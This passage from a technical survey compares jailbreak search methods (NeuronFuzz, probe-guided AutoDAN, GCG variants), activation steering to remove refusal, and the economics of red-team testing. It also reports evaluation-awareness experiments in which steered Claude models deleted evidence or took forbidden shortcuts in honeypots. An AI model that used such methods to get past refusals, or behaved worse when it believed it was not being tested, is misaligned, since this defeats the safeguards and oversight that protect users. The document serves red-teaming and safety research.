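| Gemma-3-4B | 36% | 97% / 634 | 94% / 542 | 100% / 54 | 100% / 107 | 100% / 62 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4% | 28% / 613 | 21% / 635 | 37% / 59 | 49% / 125 | 76% / 56 |
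| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 0% / none | 19% / 725 | 43% / 45 | 48% / 134 | 96% / 73 |

On the first three models, a method that uses only responses came within six percentage points of NeuronFuzz. On the other two, NeuronFuzz led the best alternative by 27 and 48 points. One would expect this pattern if sparse feedback is the problem, because the starting prompts hardly ever worked on those two models.

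The times are harder to compare because they leave out failed searches. PAIR's average of 45 seconds on GPT-OSS-20B covers only the 43 requests it solved, which were probably the easier ones, while NeuronFuzz's average of 73 seconds covers 96. NeuronFuzz's times also exclude the one-off work of building the score, which took about 18 minutes per model. NeuronFuzz generated one response per success, compared with 16 to 22 for PAIR and 180 to 304 for LLM-Fuzzer. PAIR might have done better if a stronger model had revised its prompts than Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023.

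### What the gradients contribute

The researchers also ran two weakened versions of NeuronFuzz on GPT-OSS-20B, with a larger search budget than in the main comparison. The full method found working prompts for 99% of the requests. A version that kept the score but chose the positions to edit at random found them for 21%. A version that also replaced the score with pass/fail feedback found them for 4%.

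The weakened version of NeuronFuzz, which reached 4%, is a poor stand-in for black-box search. LLM-Fuzzer also relies on pass/fail feedback, but it reached 48% on the same model. It uses a language model to rewrite, extend or combine whole prompts, while the weakened NeuronFuzz replaces a few words at random positions. Such small edits seem to depend on graded feedback much more than larger rewrites do.

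Ranking prompts by the internal score raised the success rate from 4% to 21%, and using the score's gradients to choose where to edit raised it from 21% to 99%. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing where to edit. Gradients can also be calculated for an output probability, but the study did not test them with NeuronFuzz's method of replacing words. GCG does use gradients of an output probability and found nothing on GPT-OSS-20B, but it edits prompts so differently that this result doesn't show whether the internal score is a better source of gradients. No one tested LLM-Fuzzer with an internal score either, which would show what the score adds to a search that already has good mutations.

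Testers without access to a model's internals may still benefit from a score computed on another model. The researchers optimised prompts on two open-weight models, then tried them on eight other models that they ran themselves and six that they reached through an API. The best prompt worked for an average of 70% of requests on the eight models and 44% on the six, where it ranged from 17% to 85%. These results also suggest that the search found weaknesses the models share, rather than quirks of the scores.

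### Replacing an output probability with a probe

AutoDAN already guides its search with a graded signal, the probability of an agreeing response. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) replaced that signal with a probe and left the rest of the search almost unchanged. Mechanistic AutoDAN runs each candidate through only the first part of the network and uses the probe to estimate the probability of refusal from the activations there. In each round, it runs the highest-ranked candidates through the whole model and has a judge classify the responses. A person who checked 100 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 98, although the responses were short and often incomplete.

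The most informative results are for Qwen-3.6-27B, the largest of the three models tested. The table covers 100 requests. "Linear" means logistic regression and "nonlinear" means a small neural network. The layers are the first of the model's 64, an early one and one near the middle. The search times include only producing and scoring candidates.

| Signal | Probe accuracy | Success | Search time per round | Total time per request |
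|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability (AutoDAN) | None | 0.89 | 17.4 s | 868 s |
| Linear probe, first layer | 88.2% | 0.32 | 1.5 or 1.8 s | 1,176 s |
| Linear probe, early layer | 96.7% | 0.82 | 4.8 s | 754 s |
| Linear probe, middle layer | 99.5% | 0.73 | 8.2 s | 1,000 s |
| Nonlinear probe, first layer | 88.4% | 0.28 | 1.5 s | 1,152 s |
| Nonlinear probe, early layer | 98.3% | 0.79 | 4.3 or 7.1 s | 770 s |
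| Nonlinear probe, middle layer | 99.5% | 0.82 | 7.1 s | 837 s |

The early-layer probes reached success rates of 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.89 for ordinary AutoDAN, and the paper reports that they cut the search time per round by 60% to 72%. The 60% figure may be a copying error, because the paper gives the nonlinear probe's time as 7.05 seconds in one table but 4.33 seconds in another, which would mean a saving of 75%.

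Total time fell much less, by 11% to 13%, and the times varied so much between requests that the difference was not statistically significant. Dividing total time by the average number of rounds gives about 44 seconds per round for ordinary AutoDAN and about 32 with the early linear probe. In both cases, about 27 of those seconds went on something other than search, presumably generating and judging responses. The probe also needed more rounds, 23 on average compared with 20. Mechanistic AutoDAN made scoring faster, but scoring did not take up most of the time. NeuronFuzz saves more because it does not generate responses during the search.

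On the other two models, which had 3 and 4 billion parameters, probe-guided search succeeded on 82% to 100% of requests. Collu and colleagues then reversed the score, so that the search favored the prompts that the probe rated most likely to be refused. If the score had been responsible for the success, reversing it should have sharply lowered the success rate, but the rate stayed between 90% and 99% on the smaller model and between 89% and 92% on the larger.

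Replacing words with synonyms and trying the results was evidently enough on these two models, whichever prompts the search preferred, so their high success rates are not evidence that the probe helped. Collu and colleagues report no reversal for the 27-billion-parameter model, where the question matters most. The poor results of the first-layer probes suggest that the choice of score made a difference on that model, but a bad probe might also have steered the search toward prompts less likely to succeed, so random scores would have been a useful control.

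### Other comparisons with output probabilities

*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) compared an internal score with an output probability as guides for the same word-replacement search on seven older models. The search succeeded on 6% to 80% of requests with the internal score and 0% to 50% with the output probability. The internal score did better on every model, but the researchers had chosen which layer to read it from by testing the search's success on 50 requests from the same benchmark, possibly the same 50 used in the comparison.

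Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, introduce subspace rerouting, which uses gradients to search for tokens that, when added to a prompt, move its activations from the region typical of harmful requests to that of harmless ones. They tested it on four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. When probes defined the regions, the attack succeeded 80% to 91% of the time, compared with 0% to 85% for a version of GCG.

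A third version of subspace rerouting targeted attention heads that seemed to be involved in refusal. It succeeded 94% of the time on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but so did versions that targeted random heads in the last layers. As with the reversed scores, an easy target made the guidance look better than it was. Almost any disturbance seemed to break the model, so Winninger and colleagues disregard the result.

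A less favourable result comes from Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, who tested Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. They kept GCG's search and changed its goal from an agreeing response to a smaller component along the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They measured success in several ways:

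| Method | No refusal phrase in the response | Judged harmful (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified requests | 39% | 0% |
| GCG with its usual goal | 76% | 0% |
| GCG with internal goals, five versions | 76% to 91% | 0% to 4% |
| Removing the direction from the activations | 98% | 62% |

The internal goals looked like a clear improvement when responses were judged by wording, but hardly any of the responses were harmful in content. The last row, where the activations are changed directly instead of searching for a prompt, shows that the model could produce harmful responses that the search failed to elicit. The searches were short, so longer ones might have done better.

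*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a similar problem in searches that learn from rewards, where some rewarded attempts involved no confirmed violation. NeuronFuzz does better on this point. When its prompts got past a refusal, a judge model rated the responses at about 4.3 out of 5 for convincingness and 4.2 for specificity.

### Accurate probes that guide badly

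A probe's score is useful for guiding these searches only if the text surrounding the harmful request lowers the score in the same cases in which that text makes the model more likely to comply. Every candidate contains the same harmful request, so a perfect detector of harmful requests would give all of them the maximum score, and the search could not use the score to rank them. The probe that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones may therefore be a poor choice.

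NeuronFuzz compares several ways of choosing units on Llama-3.1-8B. With its own method, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.9% of the time. A simpler statistical ranking of units did almost as well, at 97.4%, but its scores had a weaker rank correlation with jailbreak success (−0.74 instead of −0.96), and the search using them found working prompts for 82% of requests instead of 100%.

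Searches guided by randomly chosen units did far worse, with a discovery rate of 16%. At least one of the starting prompts already worked for 25% of requests, so following a bad score may be worse than not searching. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers tried every starting prompt but judged only the final result of each search.

Collu and colleagues' results on the 27-billion-parameter model point the same way, though less clearly. The linear probe at the middle layer was 99.5% accurate and led to a success rate of 0.73, while the one at the early layer was 96.7% accurate and led to 0.82. That gap of nine requests out of 100 could be chance, and the order was reversed for the nonlinear probes. The table does show that once probes are highly accurate, accuracy is little help in choosing between them.

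Internal scores can also mislead, because a prompt may lower the score without bringing the model closer to complying. Winninger and colleagues saw this when they targeted a single middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The search found prompts that the probe at that layer classified as harmless, but every jailbreak attempt failed. In later layers, the activations moved back towards the region typical of harmful requests, and the model refused. Adding a late layer as a second target raised the success rate to 54%, and targeting three layers spread through the network raised it to 100%. A probe can be accurate on ordinary prompts even if later layers can undo changes made at its layer.

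How a search uses a score also matters. In tests by Winninger and colleagues on Llama 3.2 3B, the search succeeded 80% of the time with probes and 40% with refusal directions, even though the two pointed almost the same way. They suspect that they chose a poor formula for the search with refusal directions.

A more direct way to choose a probe is to check which one best ranks past successful attempts above failed ones. NeuronFuzz did this for three models. The check needs a reasonable number of successes, but on GPT-OSS-20B there were about 14 in 4,000 attempts.

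## Changing activations directly, and whether a prompt could do the same

A tester with a debugger can pause a program and change a variable in memory. Suppose the program contains this line:

```
if (n > 0) average = total / n;
```

Suppose a program checks that n is not 0 before dividing by n. If a tester sets n to 0 just after the check, the program crashes, but no input can cause this crash because the check stops any input that would make n 0. Testers of language models can similarly edit activations while the model runs. This is often much quicker than searching for a prompt, but the tester then has to ask whether any prompt could have put the model in that state.

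### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering replaces the activation vector h at a chosen layer with

h + λv

where v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. Testers usually make this change at every token position, including the positions of the response as the model generates it. The prompt and the weights stay the same. The most common choice of v is a difference of means:

v = (average h on prompts with some property) − (average h on prompts without it)

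If a layer has two units, with average activations of (4, 1) on requests that the model refuses and (1, 1) on requests that it answers, then v = (3, 0). Setting λ = −1 moves a harmful request's activations from (4.2, 0.8) to (1.2, 0.8), much closer to the average for requests that the model answers. A common variant removes the whole component along v, which here gives (0, 0.8).

Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction of this kind controlled refusal in the chat models of the time. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Those models are now out of date, but much later work on steering and refusal builds on this result.

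Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for the sparse autoencoder features behind refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected features that point along the refusal direction and discarded those whose removal made little difference. Switching off the remaining features ended refusal on about 33% of 861 harmful prompts for Gemma and 70% for Llama.

Of these features, 1,656 of 2,538 for Gemma and 77 of 110 for Llama had been inactive on the prompts. Switching off an inactive feature should change nothing, but when the researchers switched off only the active ones, the number of successes fell to 103 prompts for Gemma and 372 for Llama. They conclude that removing some features causes inactive ones later in the computation to switch on and restore the refusal. Editing activations in the middle of a run can therefore trigger computation that the original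 prompt would not have.

### An audit of eight open models

*Breaking Bad* (2025) audited eight open-weight models with two steering methods, Universal Steering and Representation Engineering. It searched for the steering strength that produced the most unsafe responses from each model. A judge model classified the responses.

A version of Llama 3.3 70B with its weights rounded to four bits did worst, with up to 91% of its responses unsafe under one method and up to 83% under the other. Llama 3.1 8B was also highly vulnerable, while GPT-OSS-120B resisted both methods. The small Qwen and Phi models (Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4 3.8B) mostly had lower rates of unsafe responses than the large ones (Qwen3 32B and Phi-4 14B). The eighth model was GPT-OSS-20B.

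The small models' lower rates don't necessarily mean they are safer. A push strong enough to stop a small model refusing may also stop it writing coherent text, and a judge won't class nonsense as harmful. The highest rates are close to a worst case, because the search kept the strength that worked best.

GPT-OSS-120B's resistance to two steering methods is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that prompts would fail too. NeuronFuzz found working prompts for nearly every request on the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The two models may differ, so this result doesn't contradict the audit, but it suggests that a tester should still search for prompts after both steering methods fail.

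### Steering a model away from recognising a test

Developers also steer models to find out whether good behaviour in a test depends on the model recognising that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can appear in the text of a response or only in the activations.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025) reports several such experiments. The researchers took directions related to being tested, some from pairs of contrasting sentences and some from sparse autoencoder features, and steered the model away from them. They then ran scenarios where the model could misbehave. In one kind, called honeypots, it could, for example, delete evidence of misconduct without leaving a record.

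| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | Mostly 0% to 5%, at most 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The highest steered rate on the honeypots was still below the older Claude Sonnet 4's unsteered rate of about 11%. Sonnet 4's rate on research sabotage was over 40%. An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and its rate on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains some but not all of the model's good behaviour.

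One honeypot run shows why the steered figures are hard to interpret. The unsteered model had explained at length why it would not delete the incriminating files. The steered model did some routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussion, which the unsteered model rarely does when it misbehaves. Steering may have removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, or it may just have made the model reason less well.

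A second set of experiments used 50 longer scenarios run by an auditing model. Steering away from a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, mostly compliance with harmful instructions rather than pursuit of the model's own harmful goals. A model also needs to recognise suspicious content in ordinary use, so suppressing that feature could make it more compliant even if its belief about being tested had no effect.

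To check whether the features also mattered in unmodified runs, the researchers sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts from the earlier snapshot and compared the features' activations with the model's behaviour. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activations predicted misaligned actions weakly, though better than chance. This check deserves more attention than the steered rates because it involves only states that real prompts produced.

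Newer models recognise tests more often, but there is still little evidence about how this affects their behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that steering Claude Mythos Preview against test-related directions made it cooperate more with human misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

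The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a measure that does not rely on steering. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored whether an internal recognition of testing had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card offers almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour would change without that recognition. Steering can provide such an estimate, as long as the steered state resembles the model's state in ordinary use.

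### Changes without a target

All of these experiments started with a concept and looked for its direction. A tester can also change activations without knowing what to look for, as a random fuzzer flips bytes.

Andrew Mack and Alexander Turner proposed a method for this in 2024, known as unsupervised steering vectors. It looks for a vector of fixed length R that, when added at an early layer, changes a later layer as much as possible:

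maximise ‖h_later(v) − h_later(0)‖ subject to ‖v‖ = R

Here h_later(v) is the later layer's activation vector when v is added at the earlier layer. Repeating the search, with each new vector required to be at right angles to the others, gives a set of different changes that a person can try one at a time. The search needs no examples of harmful behaviour. Some of the vectors switched off refusals in the small models of the time. However, like a coverage criterion, the objective rewards any large change, whether or not it is related to a failure.

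Random noise is simpler still but less efficient. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular direction. With 4,096 dimensions the typical overlap is about 1/64, so a random push of length 64 moves the activations only about one unit along the refusal direction. Noise large enough to match the effect of a well-aimed push also disturbs everything else.

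As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots, which is good evidence that the main result was not just damage from strong steering. But ten is a small sample. If steering along one feature in four caused misaligned actions, ten random picks would still include none of those features about 6% of the time.

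Refusal may be easier to disturb. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) cites work, including *The Rogue Scalpel* by Korznikov and colleagues, suggesting that models can start answering harmful requests even when the change to their activations hasn't been carefully optimised. A steering test of refusal therefore needs a random control as much as a test of evaluation awareness does. Without one, a tester can't tell whether the chosen direction matters or whether almost any disturbance would stop the model refusing.

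### Almost no steered state has an exact prompt

In software, a path is feasible if some input makes the program follow it. Similarly, a steered model's internal state is reachable if some prompt produces it in the unmodified model. Mishra and colleagues prove that a prompt can almost never reproduce a steered state exactly.

They start from a theorem about ordinary prompts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different activation vectors at their last tokens. A map with this property is called injective.

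1. Fix two prompts s and s′, and treat the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights θ: d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².
2. Every operation in the model is smooth in a strong sense, called real-analytic: near any point, the function equals its Taylor series. So d is real-analytic too.
3. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve drawn on paper has no area.
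4. Construct one set of weights for which the two vectors differ. This rules out the possibility that d is zero everywhere.
5. Random initial weights then have probability zero of making the vectors equal. Gradient descent preserves this, because its steps cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any.

There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs of prompts at once. Their activations are separate points in a continuous space, and none of these prompts can produce the activations in between.

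Steering moves one of these points by λv. Mishra and colleagues replace the distance in step 1 with the distance between a steered vector and another prompt's natural vector, and show that this function is also not identically zero. For a random v, the probability that the two vectors are equal is therefore zero.

A difference of means needs a separate proof because it depends on the same weights as the activations. That proof assumes at least two prompts in each of the two sets, with some variety in their lengths and in the tokens at each position, which any realistic collection has. A tester could also choose v to equal the difference between two prompts' vectors, so that the steered vector matches a natural one at that position. Mishra and colleagues prove that even then the two runs almost surely diverge at the next token.

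The theorems apply to exact real numbers, but computers round. Each running vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so if each number is stored in 16 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different vectors. A token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are vectors, and some of those prompts must share exactly the same last-token vector. Counting therefore can't rule out a prompt that exactly matches a single steered vector. A match for a whole steered run is still very unlikely, because a run has one vector for every token and there are far more possible runs than prompts.

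A tester would not come across collisions of this kind. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. In Phi-4-mini the distances were 0.014, 1.336 and 9.020. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits did not produce any either.

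### Trying to turn steered activations back into text

Injectivity also means that activations identify the prompt that produced them. Nikolaou and colleagues used this to build SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the prompt from one layer's activations at every position.

1. At the first position, try tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the recorded activations.
2. Keep that token and try candidates for the second position.
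3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

This works because the activations at each position depend only on the token there and the ones before it. SipIt can therefore confirm the tokens one at a time, much as an attacker can guess a password byte by byte when the check stops at the first wrong byte. For a 20-token prompt to GPT-2, SipIt needs at most about a million tries, a tiny fraction of the number of possible prompts.

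SipIt recovered all 100 such prompts exactly. It took 28 seconds on average when it used gradients to order the candidates, and over an hour when the order was random. An earlier gradient method recovered none of the prompts. SipIt also tolerates errors in the activations smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on steered activations from three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They subtracted the refusal direction for ten harmful requests and applied a vector that gives the model an "evil" persona for ten ordinary questions. SipIt recovered the prompt from the unsteered activations every time, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. Unsteered activations were almost zero distance from those of the best-matching token, while steered activations were far from those of every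 token in the vocabulary.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the activations at the first position depend on only one token. Prompts can therefore produce only as many different vectors there as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and adding almost any sizeable vector will give activations that match none of them. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so the test could not have found a longer prompt with the same effect.

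The researchers then made SipIt accept the nearest token at each position. This mostly recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and the model responded to it as it normally would without steering. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them closer to those of any other token.

To allow for longer prompts, they placed between 1 and 64 in-context examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request, and measured how far the resulting activations were from the steered ones. On Llama 3.2 1B, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, although the measured attack success rate rose at 32 and 64 examples. On the other two models, the distance also grew, but only slightly.

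The success rate in this test was unreliable because it counted responses as successes if they lacked common refusal phrases. For one hacking request, the response after 64 examples described a harmless social media program, which would count as a success.

### The same behaviour from a different state

Mishra and colleagues correctly conclude from their theorems that successful steering does not by itself establish that a prompt could do the same. They also conclude that no real prompt produces steered behaviour, but this doesn't follow from the theorems.

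In the two-unit example, steering moved a harmful request to (1.2, 0.8). Suppose the model refuses whenever the first unit exceeds 2.5, and a reworded request produces (1.1, 1.3). The reworded request gets past the refusal even though no prompt has reached the exact steered state. Real models compute their output from thousands of numbers, but a small change in their activations also usually leaves the most likely next token unchanged. A tester needs to know whether prompts can reach any state that leads to the failure, but the theorems exclude only one such state.

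The theorems also apply however weak the steering is. If λ is a billionth, still no prompt produces exactly the steered state, although the model's responses would almost certainly be the same as without steering. Injectivity also means that different ordinary prompts give different states. For example, adding a full stop to the end of a question changes the state but usually not the answer.

In one test, for example, Mishra and colleagues put a steered response into a prompt and told Llama 3.2 1B to copy it. The test revealed no new information, since the answer was already in the prompt, but the model reproduced the text word for word while its activations remained different from the steered ones.

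Raw distance is also a poor measure of whether a prompt imitates steering. Suppose the vector has 2,048 elements and a long prefix changes each of them by 0.2 for reasons unrelated to refusal. Those changes alone add up to a distance of about 9, which could hide a perfect match along the refusal direction. Measuring how far the in-context examples moved the activations along that direction would have been more informative. Prompts can move activations in useful ways. Winninger and colleagues searched for prompts that did so, and pushed the activations of harmful requests into the region typical of harmless ones.

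The paper's better evidence comes from comparing the two kinds of attack on 572 harmful requests. The text attack, a very simple one, controls how the response begins. The table gives the share of responses without a refusal phrase.

| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
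| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

On the first six models, successful steering correctly indicated that a text attack would also work. The last model had undergone latent adversarial training, a defence that trains a model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its activations. It resisted the text attack completely, but steering still worked on it. Steering succeeded at least 91% of the time on every model, so a tester could not have used it to predict which one would resist the text attack.

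These figures need some caution because a missing refusal phrase does not make a response harmful, as Cakar and colleagues' results on Llama-2-7B showed. Dictating how a response begins also makes a refusal phrase less likely, which favours the text attack. It isn't quite the same as a prompt, because some services don't let users do it. The last model resisted one text attack but might not resist others.

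A prompt can affect evaluation awareness more than steering does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to print a marker when it detects that it is being tested. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero on every dataset, and none of the steering vectors worked as well.

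*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which adding text to the prompt changed a model's behaviour. In one honeypot environment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The researcher chose an environment where the effect was likely to show, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

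Steering therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on what prompts can do. On the model with latent adversarial training, steering succeeded where a text attack failed. In the model organism, it was less effective than a plain statement.

### Open weights and text-only access

A failure found by steering an open-weight model counts even if no prompt reproduces it, because anyone who downloads the model can edit its activations in the same way. The tester still has to check that the steered responses are harmful, not just free of refusal phrases, and compare them with the unsteered model's responses. Users could also retrain the model, so resistance to steering is only part of what would make it hard to misuse.

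A failure caused by steering a model's activations shows that the model can produce the prohibited response once something disturbs its refusal, and it may indicate which internal change to aim for. If users can reach the model only through text, the tester then has to search for a prompt that causes enough of that change and run it on the unmodified model. No constraint solver can rule out such a prompt for a language model, so if the search finds none, the tester still doesn't know whether one exists.

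Testers can still judge how plausible a steered state is by recording the range of values that real prompts produce along the steering direction, much as boundary coverage records each unit's range on the training data. If harmless requests range from 0 to 2 along the refusal direction, steering a request to 1 is more plausible than steering it to −5. Staying within the range doesn't guarantee that some prompt would produce the steered state, because the new value may be impossible in combination with the rest of the vector. Checking whether natural variation in a feature predicts behaviour, as Anthropic did, gives stronger evidence because it doesn't require editing the activations.

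Tests of evaluation awareness need a different comparison. The developer is worried that ordinary use already puts the model in a state where nothing looks like a test, not that a user will edit a closed model's activations. The comparison should therefore be with activations from real use, with the users' privacy protected. If steered test runs resemble those activations and the model misbehaves, the result is evidence about deployment. If they resemble neither real use nor an ordinary test, the edit may have caused the misbehaviour.

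## When internal guidance repays its cost

Building an internal score takes time that a tester could spend on ordinary attempts. Whether the score is worth building depends on how many failures the tester needs to find and how hard they are to find without the score.

### The break-even point

Suppose an unguided attempt costs c₀ and exposes a failure with probability p₀. Finding one failure takes 1/p₀ attempts on average, so each discovery costs c₀/p₀. A guided search has its own cost c₁ and probability p₁, plus a setup cost S that the tester pays once. Guidance becomes the cheaper option after

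n = S / (c₀/p₀ − c₁/p₁)

discoveries.

For example, if an unguided attempt takes 5 seconds and works once in 100 tries, a discovery takes 500 seconds on average. If a guided attempt takes 8 seconds and works once in 40 tries, a discovery takes 320 seconds, and the tester recovers 1,800 seconds of setup time after 10 discoveries. If guided attempts work only once in 60 tries, recovering the setup time takes 90 discoveries. At once in 70, a guided discovery takes 560 seconds, longer than an unguided one, so the tester never recovers the setup time.

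Guidance that increases the compute used per attempt therefore has to raise the chance of success by a larger factor. Some guidance, such as NeuronFuzz's score, also reduces the compute used per attempt.

### When random testing is cheaper

Böhme and Paul (2015) study the same trade-off for software in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*. They divide a program's inputs into k groups, where either every input in a group reveals the same error or none reveals any. Their systematic tester knows the groups but not which ones contain errors, and it tries one input from each group, taking c units of time per input. Their random tester takes 1 unit of time per input but may pick from the same group many times.

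They measure progress by the share x of all inputs that lie in groups the tester has already tried. The systematic tester reaches x after about ckx units of time. After n random tests, the share still untried is on average about

Σᵢ pᵢ · e^(−n·pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of inputs in group i. No term in this sum can exceed 1/(e·n), so the untried share is at most k/(e·n), whatever the sizes of the groups. It has fallen to 1 − x by the time n reaches k/(e·(1 − x)). Random testing therefore gets to x first whenever

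c > 1 / (e · x · (1 − x)).

For x = 90%, the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. For x = 99%, the limit rises to 372 milliseconds, so more thorough testing justifies much more analysis per test. These limits assume the group sizes least favorable to random testing. With groups of equal size, the limit at 90% is only about 26 milliseconds, and in Böhme and Paul's simulations systematic testing also had to be considerably faster than the general limit to outperform random testing.

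Their second result concerns the number of errors found in a fixed time n̂. If q is the share of inputs in the smallest group that reveals an error, systematic testing can win only if

c < (n̂/k) / (1 − (1 − q)^n̂).

Analysis is worth far more time when failures are rare. With 1,000 groups of inputs and enough time for 1,000 random tests, a systematic test can take at most 1.6 times as long as a random one and still be worthwhile if the smallest failing group contains one input in 1,000. That limit rises to about 100 times if the group contains one input in 100,000.

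Random testing also makes slower progress over time, because more of its tests fall in groups it has already tried. Böhme and Paul therefore propose starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones once those are likely to find more per unit of time. In 24,000 simulations, this hybrid roughly matched or beat the better of the two methods. A red team could likewise run its ordinary attacks first and build an internal score only for the requests on which those attacks fail.

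The limits themselves don't apply to language models. Nobody can divide prompts into groups that always fail or never fail, because a model that samples tokens may fail on a prompt in one run and not the next. The systematic tester also has no information about which groups contain errors, whereas an internal score is supposed to estimate this.

Böhme and Paul point out in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* that if analysis time grows with the size of the program, there is a size beyond which random testing is generally more efficient. For exact constraint solving, networks soon reach that size, because solving time grows far faster than the time needed to run the network. Reading a probe, by contrast, takes at most one pass through the network, so the time it takes stays roughly in proportion to the time needed to generate a response as models grow.

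### Break-even points for NeuronFuzz

*NeuronFuzz* reports the average time per discovery, which can stand in for c/p. On Llama-3.1-8B, its method averaged 50.7 seconds, compared with 97.7 for LLM-Fuzzer, which relies on judged responses, so guidance saved 47 seconds per discovery. Setup for Llama took 1,033 seconds (the average over the five models was 1,112), so guidance breaks even after about 22 discoveries. A red team with 100 requests to test would easily recover the setup time.

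The break-even point is very different against PAIR, which also needs no internals. PAIR took 51.4 seconds per discovery on Llama, only 0.7 seconds more than NeuronFuzz, so NeuronFuzz would need almost 1,500 discoveries to make up its setup time. PAIR was faster on three of the five models, where by this measure NeuronFuzz would never recover that time. However, PAIR also solved fewer requests on two of those three, and the reported times cover only successful searches.

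### Averages that leave out failures

Averaging queries over successes alone favors a method that solves only the easy cases. In *TemplateFuzz*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give enough detail to show how large this effect can be. They ran three fuzzers on 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, with a limit of either 50 or 100 queries per request. To account for failures, the last column of the table adds the full limit for each unsolved request to the queries used on solved ones, then divides the total by the number solved.

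| Fuzzer | Limit | Requests solved | Queries per success, reported | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 50 | 8 | 9.4 | 272 |
| GPTFuzzer | 100 | 15 | 38.7 | 272 |
| TurboFuzzLLM | 50 | 20 | 25.1 | 100 |
| TurboFuzzLLM | 100 | 33 | 46.1 | 98 |
| TemplateFuzz | 50 | 45 | 9.3 | 15 |
| TemplateFuzz | 100 | 47 | 12.9 | 19 |

At the lower limit, GPTFuzzer appears to need less than half as many queries as TurboFuzzLLM, but it needs almost three times as many when failures are included. Doubling the limit quadruples GPTFuzzer's reported average but doesn't change the actual number of queries it uses per discovery.

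The same correction works for time. If a method solves a share q of the requests, and its successful and failed searches take t and F seconds on average, each discovery costs

t + F · (1 − q)/q.

*NeuronFuzz* doesn't report F, but I can estimate it roughly from the paper's description of the experiments. PAIR could use up to 90 responses per request, and LLM-Fuzzer could run 500 rounds. I count each round as one response and assume that responses take as long in failed searches as in successful ones. NeuronFuzz runs for a fixed number of rounds before it checks the result, so its failures should take about as long as its successes.

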